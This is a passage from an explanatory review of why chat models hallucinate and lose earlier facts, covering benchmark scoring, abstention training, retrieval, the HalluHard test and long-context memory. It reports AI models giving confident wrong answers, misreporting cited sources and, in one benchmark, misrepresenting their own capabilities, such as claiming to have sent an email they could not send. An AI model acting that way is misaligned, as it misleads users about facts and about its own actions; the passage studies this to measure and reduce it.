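Chakrabarti also intervened while models were writing. A stronger model scored the candidate words, and where its scores differed sharply from the original model's, the software made the words with the most unusual differences less likely. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This is good evidence that word choice at a few points affects what comes later, but weaker evidence that the original model already had the knowledge it needed, because the intervention relied on a stronger model to find the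 risky words.

Random sampling can also introduce errors. Suppose the correct time is eight, and a model gives "eight" a probability of 0.5, "seven" 0.2 and "nine" 0.1. Dziri and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, in their case 0.6. Here that set contains "eight" and "seven", and the model would choose "seven" with probability 2/7. Always choosing the most likely token would give the correct time. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes a related fault in recent models, which can give substantial probability to the right answer and still produce a wrong one.

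Choosing the most likely token helps only when that token is correct. If a model has learned to add an opinion 60% of the time, always choosing the more likely kind of reply will make it add an opinion every time.

### Rewards for guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it a useful assistant, and they use test scores to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of these tests reward guessing.

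A test that counts only correct answers ranks a chatbot that guesses above one that admits it doesn't know. For example, two versions of a chatbot might each be certain of the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. If one version replies "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If the other guesses, it gets about 10 of them right and scores about 70, but it also gives about 30 false answers. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has some chance of being right, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday.

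Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that guesses over one that declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. They report that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly but only 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer most of the rest. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too and scored slightly higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2% for o4-mini.

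The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose answer has probability *q* of being right, the expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. If the user wants the model to answer only when it is at least 75% sure, the penalty for a wrong answer should be 3 points. The guesser in the 100-question test would then score 70 − 90 = −20, and the cautious version would still score 60.

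Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answered each question twice, and the software withheld the answer if the two versions disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But when errors carried a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

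The experiment is good evidence against using accuracy as the main measure, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the tests have caused. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although its accuracy on SimpleQA was lower than o4-mini's, so developers don't always follow the incentive to maximize accuracy. Human preferences may also contribute, and for a chatbot they seem at least as important as test scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate replies often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, and that models trained on these ratings learn the same bias.

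*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) raises a different objection. If an AI agent is filling in a web form and its internal picture of the page lacks the "Submit" button, better calibration might stop it from making a false statement about the page, but it still could not submit the form. Chakrabarti adds that models can make false claims even about facts they know. Kalai and colleagues' account allows for both problems, since it includes errors due to poor models, but changing the marking scheme would not remove either.

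### Training models to abstain

Several teams in 2026 tested training that rewards "I don't know". They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Since the model learns from text it wrote itself, this also reduces exposure bias. The questions had answers a program could check, so the results may not carry over to open conversation.

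*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared different rewards on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, using questions people typed into a search engine.

| Training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to abstain if unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41% |
| 1 point if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 56% |
| 1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75% |
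| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 72% |

Rewarding only correct answers eliminated "I don't know" responses, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. However, wrong answers became less common than before training, because the model got more questions right. Penalising errors reduced wrong answers much further, but the model gave far fewer correct answers than under the simpler reward.

Gao and colleagues traced this loss to the early stages of training, when the model produced only wrong answers and abstentions for many questions. Training therefore pushed it towards abstaining before it had learned which questions it could answer. KARL penalises abstention if any of the model's sampled answers is correct, and rewards it only if all of them are wrong. This recovered some of the lost correct answers. The paper's claim that KARL improves accuracy is true relative to the untrained model, but KARL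 gave 13.6 points fewer correct answers than training that rewarded only correctness.

The size of the reward for abstaining matters too. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option medical questions, with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a varying reward for "I don't know". A random guess earns −0.5 on average. When abstaining also earned −0.5, neither model ever abstained. When it earned 0.3, the 2-billion-parameter model answered "I don't know" to every question. The 4-billion-parameter model reduced its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. Jha and colleagues say that moderate rewards avoid a severe loss of accuracy, but that is hard to accept when correct answers fell by 19.5 percentage points. They tested on only about 100 questions, so the exact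 percentages are uncertain.

A fixed reward suits only one level of caution, but a user may want a guess about a film and near-certainty about a medicine. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to follow whatever confidence target the user states. An earlier team had tried this with the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed, but its model behaved much the same whatever the target.

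He and colleagues found that a common training step had erased the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers. The step subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, which earn 1 point each, and two wrong ones, which lose 9 points each. The average is −4, the differences are +5 and −5, and the standard deviation is 5, so the training signals are +1 and −1. If wrong answers lose only 1 point each, the signals are still +1 and −1, so the model can't learn from them that one mistake is worse than the other.

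He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards to keep the largest penalties from destabilising training. In a model with 4 billion parameters, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the target, although its accuracy was still short of 90%.

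The model did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge. It got only about 5% right when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, its accuracy still fell an average of 38 percentage points short of the target, and a model with 30 billion parameters did little better. A model needs some indication that its answer is likely to be wrong to abstain at the right time, and both models often lacked one on these questions.

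## How often do chat models hallucinate in conversation, and does search help?

A model that can't tell whether it knows an answer could look it up. In retrieval augmentation, the system fetches documents during the conversation and gives them to the model before it replies. This greatly reduces hallucination, but the model can still misreport what the documents say. Published hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions and on what the researchers count. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model from December 2025, they range from 0.8% of claims on everyday prompts to more than 50% on difficult research questions.

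### Chatbots with a retriever in 2021

Shuster, Poff and colleagues at Facebook connected chatbots to Wikipedia in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021). They started with BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. A separate program, the retriever, converts every passage of Wikipedia into a list of numbers in advance. During a chat, it converts the conversation so far into another list, scores each passage by how well the two lists match, and fetches the best few, usually five. Searching with only the user's last message gave much worse results, unsurprisingly, since a message like "How old is he?" doesn't identify the person.

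The team compared several ways of using the passages. Let *x* be the conversation, *y* the reply, *z* a passage, and *p*(*z* | *x*) the retriever's probability for that passage. The RAG-Sequence design works out the probability of the whole reply for each passage separately, then averages:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \prod_{n} p(y_n \mid x, z, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

RAG-Token averages over the passages afresh at every token:

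$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{n} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_n \mid x, z, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

The order matters when the passages describe different things. Suppose the retriever finds two equally likely passages, one about a restaurant that opened in Leeds in 1990 and one about a restaurant that opened in York in 2005, and the model always copies correctly from the passage it is using. RAG-Sequence produces only the two true combinations. RAG-Token picks the city and the year independently, so half of its replies would describe a restaurant that doesn't exist, such as one that opened in Leeds in 2005.

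A third design, Fusion-in-Decoder, processes each passage together with the conversation, and the model then draws on all the results at once as it writes. Its best version, FiD-RAG, used a retriever the team had first trained as part of a RAG model.

Researchers from the team's own lab judged about 100 replies from each model, on topics that the training conversations had not covered. They marked a reply as a hallucination if any part of it was factually incorrect or mixed up different ideas. Dziri and colleagues used a different standard, under which a harmless opinion could count as a hallucination.

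| Model | Passages | Hallucinated | Contained correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | none | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Shuster and colleagues summarised this as a reduction of "over 60%", which matches the drop of 60.3 percentage points from BART to the best model. The relative drop was 88%. Giving a model 25 passages instead of 5 made it hallucinate more. RAG-Token did worse than RAG-Sequence, which fits the restaurant example. But FiD-RAG also combines passages and did best, so combining them isn't a problem in itself.

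The team concluded that greater factuality did not seem to make the models worse at conversation, which slightly overstates the results. FiD-RAG's 7.5-point drop in engagingness could be due to chance in a sample this small, but RAG-Sequence dropped 14 points, and the team attributed the drops to replies that stuck too closely to the retrieved text.

Retrieval can correct a model's factual errors, but like a template, a retrieval system repeats outdated information it is given. In replies about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART alone said he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. FiD-RAG gave the correct birth year, 1977, but called him the current manager of Monaco. He had since left that job, but he still held it when the system's saved copy of Wikipedia was written.

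Models and search tools have improved a lot since 2021. GPT-5 Thinking with web search correctly answers 95.1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. About 3% of the answers in the test's answer key are probably wrong, so the test has little room left to measure further progress.

### HalluHard: difficult questions with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is a much harder test. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding. One legal question is whether a friend's testimony is admissible in a mechanic's assault trial, when the mechanic had told the friend the night before the crime that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, half of them with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. The medical questions come from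 published guidelines. The team chose papers and guidelines from 2023 or earlier so that they could have been in the models' training data.

After the model answers the opening question, a second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so each side has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

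An automatic judge then checks the answers in law, research and medicine claim by claim:

1. A language model extracts the individual claims that come with a citation.
2. For each claim, the judge searches the web in up to five rounds and stops once it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and picks out the relevant blocks.
4. It decides whether the reference is real and correct in every detail, and whether the source fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination.

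In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA's creators deliberately chose questions whose answers would not change. A judge that checked only whether the paper existed would have accepted the claim. Reading the full text can also keep a judge from wrongly rejecting a supported claim. SAFE, an older checker that reads only the snippets on a search results page, rejected a claim about particle physics that the cited review supported further down.

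Coding answers rarely have citations, so the judge checks for packages, functions and options that don't exist. It checks the whole reply at once, because a function that appears to be missing may be defined a few lines earlier. A single invented function fails the entire reply.

To save money, the team used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three citation subjects and sampled five claims from each reply, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. In coding, it used all 200 questions, which gave 600 replies.

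| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by slightly less than a third for GPT-5.2. But these averages combine percentages of claims with percentages of whole coding replies, so a figure such as 30.2% is not a share of either claims or replies. With coding excluded, search lowered the average share of hallucinated claims from 71% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2.

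The benefit of search was also uneven. Hallucination rates rose slightly with search for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus 4.5 in coding. Both increases are small enough to be chance, so search made no detectable difference in those two cases.

Without search, newer and larger models hallucinated less. The average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. In law, a little reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 46.4% to 28.8%. More reasoning did not help consistently, as the rate was 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting.

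Fan and colleagues suggest that models that reason more risk more hallucinations because they write longer answers with more claims. Extra claims would not by themselves raise the percentage of claims that are hallucinated, but they might if they are about more obscure facts.

Random sampling, which Dziri and colleagues had suspected of causing hallucination in older models, made little difference. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate averaged 60.0% with randomness turned off and 59.6% with it on.

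### Why search fixes references better than content

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report false references and unsupported content separately. A claim with a false reference almost always counts as unsupported too, since there is no source to support it. The last column below therefore subtracts the rate of false references from the overall hallucination rate, leaving the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but still count as hallucinations.

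| Model | False reference | Unsupported content | Real reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

With search, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 nearly stopped inventing references, but the share of GPT-5.2's claims that misreported a real source barely changed. About half of its claims that cited a real source still misreported it, as did about a quarter of those from Opus 4.5. Checking that a cited paper exists used to be a good way to detect hallucinations, but it now catches only a small share of them.

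The likely reason is that some information appears on many web pages and some on very few. A paper's title, authors and year appear on the search results page and on many other sites. The results of its third experiment may appear only in the full text, which is often a PDF, and the tested models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved. Similarly, package names appear on many sites, while the exact options a function accepts may be on one page of documentation, and the models invented function calls more often than packages.

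Opus 4.5 also cited encyclopaedia-style pages far more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap in content failures between the models. If so, Opus 4.5's lower rate comes at least as much from citing easier sources as from more careful reading. Encyclopaedia-style pages are fine for someone who wants a correct summary, but less useful to a researcher who needs the original paper.

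Search matters most for obscure facts, because models often fail to detect that they lack them. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about things that don't exist, such as a mountain called Everbriar, and about real but little-known artworks and papers. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess, although the experiment didn't test that account directly.

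### Do models hallucinate more as the conversation goes on?

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates generally rose from the first turn to the third. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, because the input at each turn includes everything the model wrote earlier. As evidence, they measured the share of false references from the first turn that reappeared later in the research conversations. It ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Opus 4.5 to 20% (34 of 166) for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

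This shows that errors do carry over, much as Chakrabarti found within single answers, but not that carry-over explains most of the increase. Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of its 256 false references, so repetition can't account for much of its increase. A mistake could also cause more errors without its reference reappearing, for instance if the model draws a conclusion from it.

Another possible explanation is that the questions got harder. The simulated user had instructions to ask specific questions, and a specific legal point is likely to have fewer relevant cases than a broad one. To separate the two causes, one could correct the errors in the first answer and ask the same follow-up questions again.

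In coding conversations, by contrast, hallucination rates fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which gives a model less room to invent. The conversations had only three turns, though, so they provide little evidence about what happens over fifty.

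### How much do these rates depend on the test?

Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions for HalluHard because existing tests had become too easy, so a rate of 30% on it doesn't mean that 30% of what a chatbot tells people is false. On LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% even without search.

OpenAI's own tests gave similarly low figures on prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to the news site Aigazine, the company's system card for GPT-5.2 (the safety report that comes with a model) reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its replies had at least one major error. The second figure is about seven times the first because a reply contains many claims. GPT-5.1 Thinking had done slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures, so newer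 models don't always improve.

HalluHard also requires more than a true claim. A true claim can still fail if the cited source doesn't contain it or the citation has a small mistake. In one case the judge rejected a reference for giving an article's pages as 637–644 when the publisher lists 637–645. That error would matter to a lawyer filing a brief, but not to most people asking a chatbot about physics teaching.

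Taking five claims from each reply stops a model from improving its score by writing less or by diluting its errors with dozens of easy facts. But the judge evaluates only claims with citations and drops those whose sources it can't open, so unsupported claims without citations don't affect the score.

The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge's verdicts matched the students' shared verdicts 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% on content. The students agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on references and 92.5% on content. In law, a human checker agreed with 94% of the judge's decisions on references and 86% on content.

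Most disagreements on content were about how closely a source must match the claim's wording. The judge rejected a fair paraphrase of a book on learning because the book did not contain the claim's sample questions for physics students. It also accepted a legal claim about puns in trademarks that went well beyond what the court had written.

With this much disagreement, a gap of two or three points between models means very little. The main results are more reliable. Opus 4.5 with search had unsupported content in 29.5% of its research claims. If the judge were wrong on 12% of all claims, and every mistake were a false alarm, the rate would still be about 17%. The large drop with search is more reliable still, because the same judge marked both versions.

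### The models of late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The test measures the share of replies that contain any error and the share that repeat the reported one. Astra was OpenAI's leading model from September 2026 until November, when OpenAI released its successor, described in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

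Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI warns that the test conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in normal use. The comparison may also favor Astra, because the test draws on conversations in which users reported errors by earlier models. If some of those reports were about Sol, the test includes questions selected because Sol got them wrong.

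OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a much lower number that got more attention, a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for Sol. It doesn't give the denominator. The test probably measures how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities, rather than how often it gets ordinary facts wrong. OpenAI lists it under alignment and says in the accompanying text that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, which is about the ratio between the two scores. Errors of this kind would include a chatbot claiming to have emailed a restaurant when it has no access to email, but not getting the restaurant's opening year wrong.

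Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI changed Astra's score from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then changed it back. Sol's score also went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test setup. That may be true, but a few points is as large as Astra's score itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

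Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that hallucination had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But in tests of the more capable Claude Opus 5, it found a surprising number of cases where the model gave an answer confidently despite being uncertain.

Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates Kalai and colleagues' warning about counting only correct answers. When Anthropic tested it on factual questions without letting it look anything up, it declined questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

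## Why do chat models lose facts and instructions given earlier?

A chat model can also lose facts and instructions that users give during a conversation. Suppose a customer tells a restaurant's chatbot in the second message that one guest can't eat nuts. Forty messages later, the customer asks about desserts, and the bot suggests the almond tart. The software may have cut the early message from the input, so the model didn't receive it. The message may also have been in the input but had no effect on the reply. Or the model may have been able to describe the allergy correctly if asked, but recommended the tart anyway.

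To find out which of these happened, the restaurant's developers can check the log to see whether the message was in the input, then ask the model, in a copy of the conversation, what the customer said about food.

### Text that is no longer in the input

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the simplest solution is to delete the earliest part of the conversation. If the window holds 4,000 tokens and the conversation has 5,000, the first 1,000 are deleted. In *DIALONG*, Bianchi, Aslan and Saito (2026) applied this rule to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. They gave each model lists of 40 statements about parts of a conversation and asked which were true. Both models did well on the parts inside the window and much worse on those outside it, although GPT-4 often indicated that it didn't have the answer. People did no worse as the conversations got longer, but they could look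 back through the transcript, so the comparison is weak evidence about human memory.

Conversations exceeded the token limits of 2020's chatbots within minutes. For *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) collected conversations between paid participants who played the same characters over as many as five sessions, as if hours or days had passed in between. Conversations in the longest set averaged about 66 messages and 1,614 tokens. BlenderBot and Google's similar chatbot Meena had a limit of 128 tokens, enough for roughly the last five messages. Roller and colleagues called such chatbots "often embarrassingly forgetful" and said they could forget even a name within a few turns.

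Several models now offer a window of a million tokens, which would hold about 600 of those five-session conversations. Few ordinary chats will fill it, but a year of daily conversations with an assistant might. Long inputs are also expensive to process, so developers have a reason to cut the history well before the window is full.

### What summaries and memories leave out

Developers can also store old messages elsewhere and put a shortened version back into the input. Xu and colleagues tried this with summaries of each session's important personal details, and measured how well a model could predict a person's first message in the next session. The model did best with summaries written by people, slightly worse with summaries written by another model, slightly worse again with the full transcript, and much worse with no record of earlier sessions. The transcript probably did worse than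 the summaries partly because it often exceeded the model's limit of 1,024 tokens, whereas the summaries fitted.

A summary leaves things out. In Xu and colleagues' data, people wrote a summary line for only 42% of messages. That is sensible for small talk, but whoever writes the summary has to guess what will matter later.

Summaries did far worse in a recent test in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used an older 7-billion-parameter model and conversations of more than 60 turns. GPT-4 scored the replies out of 10. The model scored 6.32 with the full history, 5.03 with only the last five turns, and 1.49 with a summary it updated as the conversation went on. A score that low suggests that something went wrong with this model's summaries in particular. In conversations of 5 to 12 turns, it scored 6.83 with summaries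 and 7.77 with the full history.

Searching the old messages for relevant ones worked better, with a score of 6.65, but it can miss instructions that share no topic with the current message. If a user asks the bot to begin every reply with the letter O and later asks about sport, a search for messages about sport won't find the instruction. Hong and colleagues therefore built a separate store for standing instructions. A small classifier decides which messages belong there, and the software copies them into every later input. Without this store, their system's score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. If the classifier misses an instruction, the system has to rely on the topic search to find it.

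A model's memory can also keep a mistake but lose the information needed to correct it. Kwon (2026) tested this with simple arithmetic problems in *Reclaim Evaluation*. In one, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. The conversation includes a false statement that the pens come to $27, so the model arrives at $55 and keeps using that figure. A new session then starts with only a short note about the old one. The user says the pens subtotal is wrong and asks the model to recheck it.

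Kwon compared a lossy note, which kept the wrong total but not the quantities and prices, with a note that kept the quantities and prices but not the total. Llama-3.1-8B and Grok 4.3 never gave the right answer with the lossy note, but did at least 99% of the time with the other. Padding the lossy note with filler until it was at least as long as the other note made no difference.

As Kwon acknowledges, the models' failure to recompute the total is expected, because nobody could do it without the items. The more interesting result is that all six models below declined to answer when given an empty note, but some confidently gave a wrong total when given the lossy one.

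| Model | Wrong answer from the lossy note | Repeated the stored total when a number was compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

The claim in Kwon's subtitle, *A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One*, held for four of the eight models in the study, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, when they could answer in free text. The OpenAI and Anthropic models declined to answer whether the note was lossy or empty. But programs that call a model often require it to fill in a field, and when Kwon required a number for the total, the OpenAI and Anthropic models mostly returned the old total from the lossy note. With an empty note, they often gave a wrong number too, but never the old total. A wrong total that matches last week's is probably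 harder to notice.

Kwon wrote these notes from a template, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real memory systems discard the working behind a conclusion. It does suggest a simple improvement, which is to instruct the model writing the notes to keep the source rather than the conclusion. With that instruction, the correction succeeded in 49% to 88% of cases, and in all cases when a leading model wrote the notes. This works only if the source is short and easy to identify, like a list of nine pens and seven notebooks. The reasons behind a month of planning may not fit in a note.

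Keeping the whole conversation in the input doesn't guarantee that a model will correct its mistakes either. With the prices still available in every trial, Llama-3.1-8B fixed the total 79% of the time when the user pointed out the wrong subtotal immediately, but only 50% of the time after the model had built on it for eight turns. Each percentage is based on only 24 trials.

### Text that the model receives but doesn't use

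Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, measured how much the history influenced the small chatbots of the time. They trained several models on ordinary conversations, then damaged the history in the test conversations and checked whether the models got worse at predicting the reply a person had written.

Their measure was perplexity. If the history is *x* and the person's reply has *K* tokens, y₁ to y_K, the perplexity is

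$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. If some kind of damage barely raises perplexity, the model was making little use of what the damage destroyed.

The table gives results for Persona Chat, a collection of small talk between strangers playing assigned characters. The transformer is a small version of the design behind today's chat models. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes words one after another, and this one also has an attention mechanism.

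| Change to the history | Transformer | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 40.78 | 42.90 |
| Shuffle the words within every message | +0.01 | +2.03 |
| Shuffle the order of the messages | +1.22 | +6.70 |
| Reverse the order of the messages | +1.41 | +11.61 |
| Keep only the last message | +1.90 | +4.44 |

Shuffling the words makes a conversation almost unreadable for a person, but it lowered the transformer's average probability for each token of the reply by only about 0.02%. Every change here affected the LSTM's predictions more, even though they were slightly worse to begin with.

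The 0.01 figure shows that the transformer ignored word order, but it may still have used the words themselves. Sankar and colleagues suggest that it treated the history as an unordered bag of words. The transformer did use the history when the task depended on it. On another dataset, in which two people work out which friend they have in common, deleting everything except the last message nearly tripled its perplexity, from 10.63 to 30.74. In small talk, many replies would fit almost any history, so a model gains less from tracking the history in detail.

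The transformer also had only two layers and was trained on about 11,000 conversations. The results are good evidence that complaints about forgetful chatbots had a basis in 2019, but these results don't apply to models that can summarise a novel. Researchers now mostly ask whether a model uses a fact equally well wherever it appears in a long input.

### The middle of a long input

Earlier models used facts at the beginning and end of the input better than facts in between, an effect known as "lost in the middle". When GPT-3.5 answered questions using a set of documents, moving the one containing the answer to the middle could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

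Attention is part of the explanation. For each token it processes, the model distributes weights over the tokens so far, and these add up to one, so the average weight shrinks as the text grows. The distribution is also very uneven. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, which normally carries no meaning. Newer designs can reduce this to about 5%. But in the paper's own experiments, which used tiny models of about a million parameters, changes in the attention on the first token didn't go together with changes in position bias, so fixing one may not fix the other.

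*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives models' weaker use of text in the middle of the input from the design of the network. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the opening of the text feeds into everything that follows. Each layer also adds its input to its output, which gives the most recent tokens a direct route to the prediction. Text in the middle has neither advantage. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that the pattern comes largely from the kinds of retrieval that training demands, and notes that its shape varies with the model, the length of the input and the task.

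The effect of position is now much smaller in leading models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and tested that document in five positions, using 500 questions in each language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Most models still did slightly better when the document was at the beginning or end, and reasoning before answering further reduced the differences between positions. DeepSeek-V4's gap was wider in Arabic, at 6.2 points.

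Even a model with no position bias would show some gap on this measure, because the best of five scores is almost always a little above the worst. On the other hand, the other 19 documents were random ones from the same collection. A search engine would return documents on the same subject as the right one, which are harder to rule out.

Other recent tests suggest that length is still a problem when the task is harder than finding one fact. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash always found a single fact and the evidence for it in texts of up to a million characters. GPT-5 scored 94% at that length, but only 81% when it had to combine several facts. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 used evidence least when it was in the middle of the input, even at lengths of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

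The position effect varies by task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long documents, models did worst in the middle on tasks involving single words or whole paragraphs, but most did best there when filling in a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes this to models matching surface clues, such as repeated words, rather than following the text.

The clearest evidence that length itself does harm comes from giving a model the same facts in both long and compact contexts. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) did this with three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. All three used the evidence much less as the surrounding text grew to 32,000 tokens. When the evidence was compact, the two Qwen models used it almost fully, but Gemma3-12B still fell short. The Qwen models, at least, had trouble picking out the facts rather than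 understanding them.

If these results apply to chat, a model is more likely to forget a fact that a user mentions halfway through a long conversation than one in the opening message. But the test questions refer directly to the fact the model has to recall. When a customer who mentioned an allergy earlier asks only about desserts, the model also has to recognize that the allergy matters.

### Rules that a model can repeat but doesn't follow

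Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, built StateTrack-Bench to test separately whether a model remembers a rule and whether it follows it. Early in the conversation, the user states a rule in full, such as a requirement that every reply have exactly three bullet points. The user then sends several messages on related subjects without repeating the rule. Some of these messages invite a reply that would break it, for instance by asking for the pros and cons of every option.

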